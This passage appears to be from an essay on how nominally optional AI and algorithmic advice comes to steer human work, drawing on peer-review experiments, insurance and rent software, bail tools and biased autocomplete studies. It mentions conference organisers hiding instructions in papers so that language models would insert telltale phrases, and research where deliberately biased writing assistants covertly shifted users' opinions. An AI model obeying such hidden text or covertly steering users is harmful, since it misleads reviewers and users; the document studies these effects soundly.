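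How often advice appears also matters. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people recruited online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. One group made their own estimates and then always saw an algorithm's estimate, which they accepted 30.5 per cent of the time. Another group saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second model predicted that it would help, in 37 per cent of cases, and accepted it 73.5 per cent of the time.

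Better timing explains only a little of that difference. Another group saw the estimate in randomly chosen cases and still accepted it 68.3 per cent of the time. People may have taken its appearance as a sign that they had made a mistake, or those who saw it every time may have learned to ignore it. Accuracy averaged 0.578 out of 1 with either random or constant advice, compared with 0.622 with well-timed advice. Showing advice less often can therefore more than double how often people accept it, even after they have given their own answer, without making them more accurate.

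### The ICLR 2025 experiment

The clearest test of optional advice took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. About four researchers review each paper, describing its strengths and weaknesses, asking the authors questions and giving scores. Submissions had risen by 61 per cent in a year, and authors at such conferences increasingly complained of reviews that said little more than "not novel". In *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou, 2024), the organisers announced that an AI system would comment on a random selection of reviews. Reviewers could ignore the comments, the system would not edit anything, and the comments would play no part in decisions on papers.

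For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were due to receive LLM feedback. The system waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, so the reviewer could correct typos, and then commented once.

Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, given different instructions, produced the feedback. Two "actors" read the paper and the review, but not the scores, and separately drafted comments. An aggregator merged their lists, a critic removed comments that were wrong or petty, and a formatter paired each remaining comment with the passage it concerned. The models looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks in the review.

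Four automated reliability tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. None of them checked whether a comment was right about the paper, which was the critic's job. If the feedback failed a test, the system started over. After a second failure it sent nothing, which happened with 829 reviews. Another 2,692 reviews needed no feedback.

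The designers wanted the system to improve reviewers' existing comments without adding new ideas, but it is hard to do one without the other. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification and neglected tasks such as object detection. The system suggested asking the authors about this and supplied two sample questions, one of them about the special challenges of the other tasks. The reviewer pasted in both, word for word. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The reviewer may have meant that all along, but the comment now asked the authors for new results.

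Reviewers updated 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, or 26.6 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. This comparison may slightly overstate the tool's effect because it leaves out reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that never received any, most of which were already good. Even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4 per cent, so the feedback raised updating by at least 13 percentage points. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) gives the same counts of reviews that received feedback and reviews that were updated.

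Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about two thirds of those sent to people who updated their reviews and about 18 per cent of all those the system sent. The researchers used the model that had written the suggestions, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to decide which ones counted as adopted, though they did validate this procedure.

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of a review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
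| Reviewers who changed a score in that period | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' rebuttals | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal period | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3%, not significant |

Reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to update, and those who submitted early were more likely to do so. The 14-word difference between the randomly formed groups is a fairer estimate of the feedback's effect. The longer rebuttals and replies may mean that authors had more specific points to answer, but they also mean more work for them and the reviewers.

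To measure quality, Thakkar and colleagues showed two AI researchers the original and updated versions of 100 reviews without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the updated version 89 per cent of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say that the feedback improved quality in 89 per cent of cases, which is too generous. Each of the 100 reviewers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60 per cent of them, whereas most reviewers who got feedback changed nothing. The researchers may also have favoured longer reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at the 2022 NeurIPS conference in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything useful. Still, such a strong preference probably reflects some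 real improvement, since the suggestions asked for specific sections, examples and reasons.

### How free the reviewers were

The ICLR tool clearly met the first three conditions. Reviewers could refuse by doing nothing, the organisers told them so, and refusing took no longer than reading an email. Accepting took more work, because they had to reopen a review they had finished. One reviewer quoted in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) objected to this: "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again".

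Reviewers had less reason to be sure that they could ignore the feedback without penalty. To know that they can refuse a suggestion, they must also know that refusing is safe. Authors, other reviewers and the area chairs who oversee the reviews could not see the feedback, but the program chairs, who run the conference, could. The email that Chen and colleagues reproduce came from the address of the "ICLR Associate Program Chair" and said that the chair had posted feedback on the review. There is no sign that anyone held a refusal against a reviewer. But reviewers at these conferences usually submit papers too, and they depend on the goodwill of the people in charge. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, warned in 2026 that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected without review. If a conference had both that rule and a feedback tool visible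 to its chairs, a cautious reviewer might take a suggestion as a warning, whatever the organisers had promised.

Nearly three quarters of the ICLR reviewers who got feedback left their reviews unchanged, which is the best evidence that they felt free to do so. They had not necessarily considered the suggestions and disagreed, though. Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers, of whom 40 had considered revising and 29 did. Some of those who didn't revise found the suggestions redundant or superficial, and one blamed laziness. More experienced reviewers revised less often. The respondents were volunteers and revised about twice as often as reviewers in the experiment, so the survey's percentages are a poor guide to reviewers in general, but it does show that reviewers can leave a review unchanged for several quite different reasons.

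People also took advice they did not think much of. One reviewer told the researchers that the tool was not very useful, but he had added a few sentences based on its suggestions, lengthening his comments from about 200 words to 250. His additions do not prove that he found the advice helpful.

### Better reviews and unchanged judgement

Several findings suggest, but do not establish, that the ICLR tool improved the writing and left the judgement to the reviewers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their scores changed on average or in how many papers the conference accepted. One reviewer in the survey reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

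But slightly more reviewers in the feedback group changed a score, and an average can stay the same if some scores go up and others go down. A reviewer's judgement also includes what she chooses to criticise. The tool pushed reviewers to name the experiment, comparison or reference that would meet their concern. That is easy when a comparison is missing, but hard when a reviewer senses that an idea is not very interesting, even though she may be right. If reviewers began to leave out concerns that are hard to make specific, their reviews might look better but convey less of what they thought, and average scores and acceptance rates might not show it.

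Something like this may happen when reviewers use language models on their own initiative. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that reviewers who used them devoted more of their reviews to summary and less to originality. The comparison was not randomised, so these reviewers may have had less to say about originality anyway.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger randomised trial at ICML 2026, which tested permission to use AI rather than advice from it. One policy let reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate anything, while the other banned them. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the first group and 26.5 per cent of the second, with average scores of 3.31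 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to different policies, they found no difference in quality.

These results fit the pattern at ICLR, where the text also changed more than the outcome. They can't show that AI assistance has no effect on judgement, because many reviewers under both policies broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. One respondent said they had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". The average effect could be near zero even with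 many such cases, as long as they didn't all change judgements in the same direction.

The ban was a command in Hobbes's sense, with a penalty attached. The organisers hid instructions in the papers for language models to insert telltale phrases into reviews. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers. More than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under the ban ignored it, which shows that a message's influence is only loosely tied to its formal status. People can disobey an order despite the risk or follow a suggestion they were free to ignore.

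*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports a randomised experiment on 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, in which sending authors personalised AI comments raised the share of manuscripts they revised within a month by 12.55 per cent relative to the control group. In 2026, the AAAI conference published an AI-written review alongside the human ones for every paper that entered full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But because all of these papers received an AI review, there was no comparison group to show how the human reviewers would have judged on their own.

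NeurIPS designed its 2026 trial to look more closely at how reviewers work with AI. For each paper, a participating reviewer works under one of three conditions: alone, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. The system logs everything the reviewer and the model write to each other, so researchers can trace whether a criticism in the final review first came from the reviewer or the model.

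## How advice that may be ignored comes to control the work

Most ICLR reviewers who received AI feedback did not change their reviews, and they faced no consequences. The advice from other tools is also formally optional, but the people who receive it have much more to lose by ignoring it.

A tool has de facto control over someone's work if the work follows the tool's advice, whatever that advice is, because refusing is burdensome, futile or no longer considered. This can happen without anyone intending it. It can also happen when the advice is excellent, and then the control will do no visible harm until the advice gets worse.

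### Control and justified deference

Frequent agreement with advice doesn't prove control, because people also follow advice that deserves to be followed. Someone who defers for good reasons, unlike someone who is controlled, would stop if the advice turned bad.

Suppose two clinicians each accept 95 of a tool's 100 suggestions for grading criteria. A software fault then makes ten of the next 100 suggestions medically wrong. One clinician rejects nine of the ten, and the other accepts them all. Only the second clinician follows the advice whether it is right or wrong, but nobody could have known that from the earlier acceptance rates, which were identical.

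Deference can be justified without checking every suggestion. The first clinician could rely on a colleague who tests the tool each month and warns everyone when it gets worse, as long as she would act on the warning. But being willing to refuse bad advice isn't enough. If she can't recognise bad advice and nobody will tell her about it, her criteria will follow the tool as closely as if her job depended on following it. Control also comes in degrees, which researchers can measure by varying the advice at random.

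### The argument that refusal is only nominal

There is a simple argument for expecting control wherever an acceptance check stands downstream of the advice:

1. The developer tunes the advisory tool to what the acceptance check accepts.
2. The check decides whether a person's work counts.
3. People need their work to count, because they need the pay, the job or the place on the shortlist.
4. So their freedom to refuse the advice is nominal.

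The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises show that taking the advice is a safe way to pass the check, but not that it is the only way. The argument also holds only if work that departs from the advice fails much more often, and whether it does depends on the pipeline.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *a* be the chance that the work passes if the person follows the advice and *r* the chance if she refuses. Passing is worth *v* to her, refusing costs her *c* in extra effort, and having her own version used, rather than the tool's, is worth a further *b*. Refusing is worthwhile if *r*(*v* + *b*) − *c* is greater than *av*, which means that

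*b* > ((*a* − *r*)*v* + *c*) ÷ *r*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinician earns 10 dollars for each accepted criterion, the tool's wording passes 95 per cent of the time, and refusing it takes a dollar's worth of her time. If her own wording passes 90 per cent of the time, she should refuse whenever she values her version at more than about 1.70 dollars. If it passes half the time, the threshold is 11 dollars, which is more than the criterion pays. If it passes one time in ten, the threshold is 95 dollars, and only a clinician who cares very strongly about her own wording will keep refusing.

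The first premise is literally true for Caterpillar's writers, because their checker ran on the translation system's own analysis software. It is doubtful for job applicants, because vendors of résumé advice rarely know which screening model an employer uses. It is false for ICLR, where no automated check judged the revised reviews.

The second premise depends on what happens to rejected work. In the project that built rubrics for office documents, automatic flags only determined which criteria a person reviewed first, so a good criterion could be kept even if it was flagged. A check that discards work without anyone reading it has much more power.

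The third premise holds best for people with few alternatives. An annotator who is paid only for accepted items needs their work to pass today, while a salaried engineer can spend an afternoon disputing a tool's advice. The argument is strong for piecework with an automatic check and weak for volunteers whose work a colleague will read anyway. Rejection is only one of several ways that advice can come to control work, and some of the others don't involve an acceptance check.

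### Nursing-home stays and the predicted discharge date

Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Many of its insurers have hired naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a facility.

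Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the algorithm for the health news site STAT, report that it predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

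NaviHealth told STAT that it used the prediction to guide families and care providers, not to decide coverage. UnitedHealth similarly told Healthcare Dive that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which has reviewed many such denials, told Ross and Herman that a tool the firms call suggestive "ends up being a hard-and-fast rule".

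Hospitals' requests for care also had to pass a check. One case-management director in Texas complained that naviHealth would not approve skilled nursing for a patient who could walk 50 feet, even one with poor balance who lived alone. If she was right, hospital clinicians were free to report poor balance, but doing so could not get skilled nursing approved for a patient who could walk that far.

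Patients or providers eventually get most denials of skilled nursing reversed, according to federal records cited by Ross and Herman, but holding out until then is difficult. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, her daughter made, by her own estimate, a hundred phone calls. The family lost two appeals and faced a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

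Most patients don't appeal a denial. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of those denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals, so roughly one denial in ten was reversed. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage plans, whether or not they used an algorithm. They also don't show that 80 per cent of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The "90 per cent error rate" in news stories about nH Predict has the same limitation, because plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth derived it from the small share of denials that patients challenged.

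naviHealth put more direct pressure on its own staff. According to documents obtained by STAT and described in the AI Incident Database, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork. The *Barrows* complaint (2023), a lawsuit against the insurer Humana, also alleges that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, whether or not a patient needed more care.

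For a patient like Walter, 1 per cent of 16.6 days is four hours. A case manager could have used more discretion if the company applied the target to her average across many patients, but she would still have needed a short stay to offset a long one.

The company's denial and the documents can both be accurate. People, not the algorithm, may have made every coverage decision while working under a target that the algorithm set. An adherence target comes very close to the definition of de facto control, because it rewards stays that match the prediction, whether that is 17 days or 30.

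Much of this is still in dispute. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose rehabilitation UnitedHealthcare stopped covering after about 19 days, is the lead plaintiff in a case filed in Minnesota in November 2023. In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). By late September, when Potter wrote, the lawsuit had survived a major challenge but had not established how far the predictions determined what staff did.

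### Rents that managers were free to change

A company can also steer people without setting a target, by making its advice slower to refuse than to accept. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, estimates that it has at least 80 per cent of the US market for such software. Each morning, a property manager sees a recommended price for each floor plan, or type of apartment, in the building. She can accept it, keep the previous day's price or enter a different one.

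The US Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) alleges that a manager could accept all of RealPage's price recommendations at once but had to refuse them one by one, writing a "specific business commentary" for each refusal. She had to cite something the software couldn't take into account, such as building work, rather than just a preference for another price. Her explanation went to a RealPage pricing adviser, and if the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to her regional manager, who was typically her boss. A client complained that RealPage had "made it hard to do anything but" accept.

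A manager who rejected ten recommendations had to write ten explanations, but she could accept all ten in a few seconds. If she was only slightly unhappy with a price, she would probably accept it.

Landlords who wanted to save even those few seconds could have the software accept recommendations automatically. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3 per cent in a day and 8 per cent in a week. The government quotes internal training material that describes building clients' trust until they let the feature run with limits so wide that it in effect accepted everything. If a landlord didn't want the feature, advisers were trained to suggest switching it on with limits of zero, at which it would accept no changes, and the only decision left would then be how far to widen the limits.

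ProPublica reports that tenants in a separate lawsuit alleged that an update to the software recorded which employees had asked to deviate from a price, and that some property managers' pay depended partly on compliance. If so, those employees had a personal reason to accept a recommendation even if they had plenty of time to refuse it.

RealPage answered that landlords are free to reject its prices, PBS reported, and that customers accept them less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. Requiring managers to explain why they reject a price can also be useful. A manager with several empty apartments may panic and cut the rent too far, and one client valued the advisers for stopping managers from acting on emotion. But managers can also accept a price for emotional reasons, and RealPage didn't ask them to explain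 why they accepted one.

The government puts acceptance at 40 to 50 per cent of new-lease recommendations between January 2017 and June 2023, which roughly agrees with RealPage's figure. It counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price is within 1 per cent of it. The Justice Department argues that this measure understates the software's influence, because nearly 60 per cent of final prices were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent.

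The complaint documents the pressure on managers much better than its effect, and neither set of figures settles whether the software controlled the rents. If the software recommends raising a rent by 2 per cent and the manager leaves it where it was, the final price is still within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation, so the wider bands count some refusals as acceptances. The narrow band misses influence that builds up over time. A manager who accepts a 2 per cent rise on Monday and rejects another on Tuesday has an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, but the rent has gone up. To find out how far prices followed the software, someone would have to compare what managers did when it recommended different prices for similar apartments.

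RealPage settled with the federal government without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case was still going on, according to WSOC-TV. The settlement deals mostly with rivals' confidential data, which the Justice Department says the software used to set rents. But the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also bars RealPage from offering software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject a price. RealPage may not reward users for accepting prices, or its own employees for getting them to accept. The software may still accept prices automatically if each user sets the limits herself.

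These terms restrain the company that gives the advice, but the judgment expressly allows a landlord to record why its managers reject prices. A manager whose employer reads those records may still accept a price to avoid having a rejection recorded.

### Judges and the fear of blame

Judges have no pricing adviser to satisfy and can usually depart from a recommendation with a sentence of explanation. But a judge's reputation may suffer if she releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime and a newspaper names her, while nobody will find out if she detains someone who would have done no harm.

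A recommendation changes how much blame a judge bears for a failure. Suppose that following the advice leads to a visible failure with probability *p*, and departing from it does so with probability *q*. If the judge bears all the blame for a failure after departing, but only a share *s* of it after following the advice, and she cares only about blame, she will depart only when *q* is smaller than *s* × *p*. With a 10 per cent chance of failure under the advice and 40 per cent of the blame, her own judgement would have to fail less than 4 per cent of the time. If it failed 5 per cent of the time, half as often as the advice, she would still expect less blame from following the advice.

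A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a scoring tool rated as low or moderate risk, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Alex Albright compared cases in which judges received this lenient recommendation with cases in which they did not. The recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by about 40 per cent. Albright argues that the recommendation, rather than the prediction behind it, protected judges from blame if a released defendant did something terrible.

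That is an interpretation of the judges' behaviour, since the data don't record what they were afraid of. It also makes the case less sinister, because if fear of the newspapers had been making judges too strict, cover for leniency may have freed them to do what they already thought was right. But a recommendation to detain would provide the same cover for strictness, and a judge who privately disagreed would have to release the defendant entirely at her own risk.

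Kentucky's judges also departed from the advice they were given. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the state's risk-assessment law changed how judges set bail at first, but that the change faded as they returned to old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. People can use a right to refuse advice badly, which is an argument for limiting that right in some settings. But limiting it openly, with a rule that someone can challenge, is different from calling the advice optional while fear of blame pushes people to follow it.

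### Skills that fade and choices that narrow

In the cases so far, the person under pressure knew that she disagreed. If she loses the skill she needs to notice a bad suggestion, she won't see anything to disagree with, and she may never think of refusing even though she is formally free to.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for some of the difference. Still, the doctors were experienced,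 and the period was a matter of months.

Writing grading criteria is not much like watching a video feed for small growths, so we can infer little from the size of that effect about the clinicians in the rubric example. The worry about losing skill applies to them more readily. A clinician who has accepted drafts for a year has had less practice at asking what a good answer must contain. A new colleague who has always worked from drafts may never have learned to ask, and a study that compares people before and after a tool arrives would miss her. Advice can also teach. A reviewer who reads three good comments on her vague criticisms may write a more specific review next time without help.

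A system can also narrow a person's choices before they see them. *Does the human still make the decision?*, by benjosaur, draws on experience building AI tools in government, where one rule is not to delegate decisions to AI. In the essay's example, thousands of people respond to a public consultation on a proposed policy, a language model labels the themes in their responses, and officials make the final decision. But a theme that the model left out or merged with another is unlikely to affect that decision. Choosing the themes takes judgement, and different reasonable choices could lead to different policies.

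According to the complaint about RealPage's software, the manager's decision each morning sets only the price of a floor plan. The software then works out the price of each apartment and each length of lease, using data about competitors in some of those steps. Even a manager who overrode every recommendation would therefore charge rents that the software had partly shaped.

Something always frames a decision. Before language models, junior officials summarised the consultation, and they had opinions too. benjosaur concedes that different people would reach different conclusions anyway, so a different outcome doesn't prove that anyone lost control. The test is whether the range of outcomes shifts. An official who distrusts a summary can ask for the responses and read fifty of them. Earlier framing becomes control when officials can't go back like that, or when it takes so long that nobody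 does.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given the workers a risk score based on the family's records. For some of the highest scores, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

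A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether the workers noticed the errors. The workers had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so it did influence them. But they were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

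This is how people behave when they defer for good reasons. They take the advice into account and follow it less when it is wrong. It is also a counterexample to the idea that any extra effort or supervision turns advice into control. RealPage's managers and the call workers both had to involve a supervisor in some refusals, so that requirement can't explain any difference between the two cases.

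The call workers had some advantages that other people at the edges of a pipeline lack. They had listened to the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score looked strange. Their job was also to protect children, not to match the score. An annotator who sees one answer and one suggestion, and has limited time, has much less to go on. The study shows only that errors made the workers less likely to follow the score, not that they caught every error.

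Together, the hotline study and the ICLR experiment make it hard to argue that advice becomes control simply because a machine gives it. The naviHealth documents suggest that advice can become control when an employer punishes people for not following it. Nobody has comparable evidence for much of the ordinary work that falls between these cases, including most labelling and specification writing.

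### What the law counts as a decision

Courts and regulators have also encountered this problem. Many legal protections apply only to automated decisions, so a company has an incentive to say that its system merely advises and that a person decides.

A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after a lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The question was whether calculating a score could be such a decision.

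The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The EU court also pointed to a gap that would open if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

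As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

"Draws strongly" covers more than de facto control. A bank that follows accurate scores but would drop them if they became unreliable still draws strongly on them, even though it has good reasons to defer. The evidence before the court was also about low scores, and a bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score while considering other applicants carefully. The breadth fits the rule's purpose, because an applicant who has been refused a loan needs an explanation whether or not the bank was wise to trust the score.

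Under British rules in force since February 2026, by contrast, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act introduced the change and is more permissive than the EU's rule. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may generally automate significant decisions as long as people can find out about a decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

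Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, human involvement must be active rather than token, and the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer's work ends before there is a particular case to decide. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026, so these details are not settled law.

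Training is a sensible requirement, but it addresses only some of the ways advice becomes control. It would help a reviewer who can't tell a good score from a bad one, but would do little for a well-trained case manager with a 1 per cent target. Formal sign-off can achieve even less. Potter describes a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna in which the plaintiffs allege that its doctors denied claims in batches, at a rate of about one per second. If that is true, qualified doctors approved every denial but did not have time to consider the claims.

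Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, based on its contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of them described their automated tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in practice making decisions with significant effects on candidates. The employers took part voluntarily and so were probably more confident than average about their compliance, which means the problem may well be worse elsewhere. The finding also bears on the second premise of the argument above, because in hiring, at least, a check that an employer describes as advisory may in practice determine the outcome.

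All these rules protect individuals from decisions about themselves. They fit the job applicant and the borrower well, but they don't clearly cover the shaping of labels or specifications. When a clinician follows a tool's suggestion to replace "takes his kidneys into account" with a warning about ibuprofen, nobody has made a decision about her, and the patients whom the trained model will advise are not yet identifiable people with a claim to an explanation. If the company rejected so many of her criteria that she lost income, she might argue that the rejections were significant automated decisions about her. If she won, she could contest the rejections, but that right would not itself cover the wording of the rubric.

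The RealPage settlement comes closer because it protects the act of refusing advice, regardless of whom the decision concerns. But it binds only one company, and the government obtained it to stop landlords from aligning their rents. It does not require firms that sell advice to annotators or engineers to make refusal easy.

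## Steering that people do not notice

Unnoticed steering is a change in a person's work or views that a tool causes without the person recognising it. The property managers who had to write a reason for rejecting each of RealPage's prices at least knew which prices they disliked, but a right to refuse advice does little for someone who hasn't noticed that the advice is changing her work.

### Three things a person can fail to notice

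The invented clinician who writes grading criteria may not notice that the tool's advice consistently pushes her criteria in one direction. Suppose she writes general duties, such as taking a man's kidneys into account, and the tool suggests replacing nearly every one with a rule about a named drug. Each suggestion looks sensible, and the pattern is visible only to someone who reads a hundred of them together.

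She may also not notice that her own work or opinions have changed. After six months she writes about named drugs without prompting, and if a colleague asks, she says she has always done it that way.

Or she may not notice that the software has saved its own wording in place of her sentence. When a reviewer asks her to defend the criterion, she defends the software's version.

One of these failures can occur without the others. A clinician who has noticed the lean towards named drugs may still not know how far her own criteria have shifted. Someone can detect a lean by comparing many suggestions with one another, a shift by comparing her work with what she would have written alone, and a replacement by checking the record against what she entered.

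Open persuasion differs from unnoticed steering because the listener knows that someone is trying to convince her and can weigh the reasons. Manipulation is closer to unnoticed steering. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They call an influence covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. They count coercion as open, like persuasion, because a person who gives in to a threat knows about the threat.

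Steering can go unnoticed even when nobody has such a purpose. The developers at the invented company wanted criteria that a grader could apply, and writing the rubric that way left out naproxen, which nobody had intended. The message can also be in full view. A writer can read an autocomplete suggestion, which may contain a good argument, but cannot see which other arguments the software might have offered.

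### Autocomplete with a built-in bias

The best evidence that writing tools can change opinions comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately biased the tool. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes one in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for that answer, and more likely to say afterwards that they believed it. Most did not notice the bias. AIhub quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

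Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people. In the first, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without AI help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could press tab to insert them. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The researchers then surveyed everyone, hiding the question about testing among unrelated ones.

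On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. That is equivalent to almost half the group moving one step, say from "not sure" to mildly in favour, and the rest not moving.

Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, so the information in the arguments can't explain all of the shift. The comparison doesn't show what explains the rest. People may skim a list, but a suggestion at the cursor appears while they are looking for something to say and continues their sentence.

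About 30 per cent of the autocomplete group accepted no suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose not to accept any, comparing them with people who wrote alone gives a less reliable result than the main comparison. But people who rejected every suggested argument for testing were probably less keen on it already, which would make a shift in its favour harder to detect.

The second experiment dealt with such differences by measuring opinions weeks in advance. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned left or right depending on the topic. Opinions again moved in the direction of the suggestions, while those of the control group did not change.

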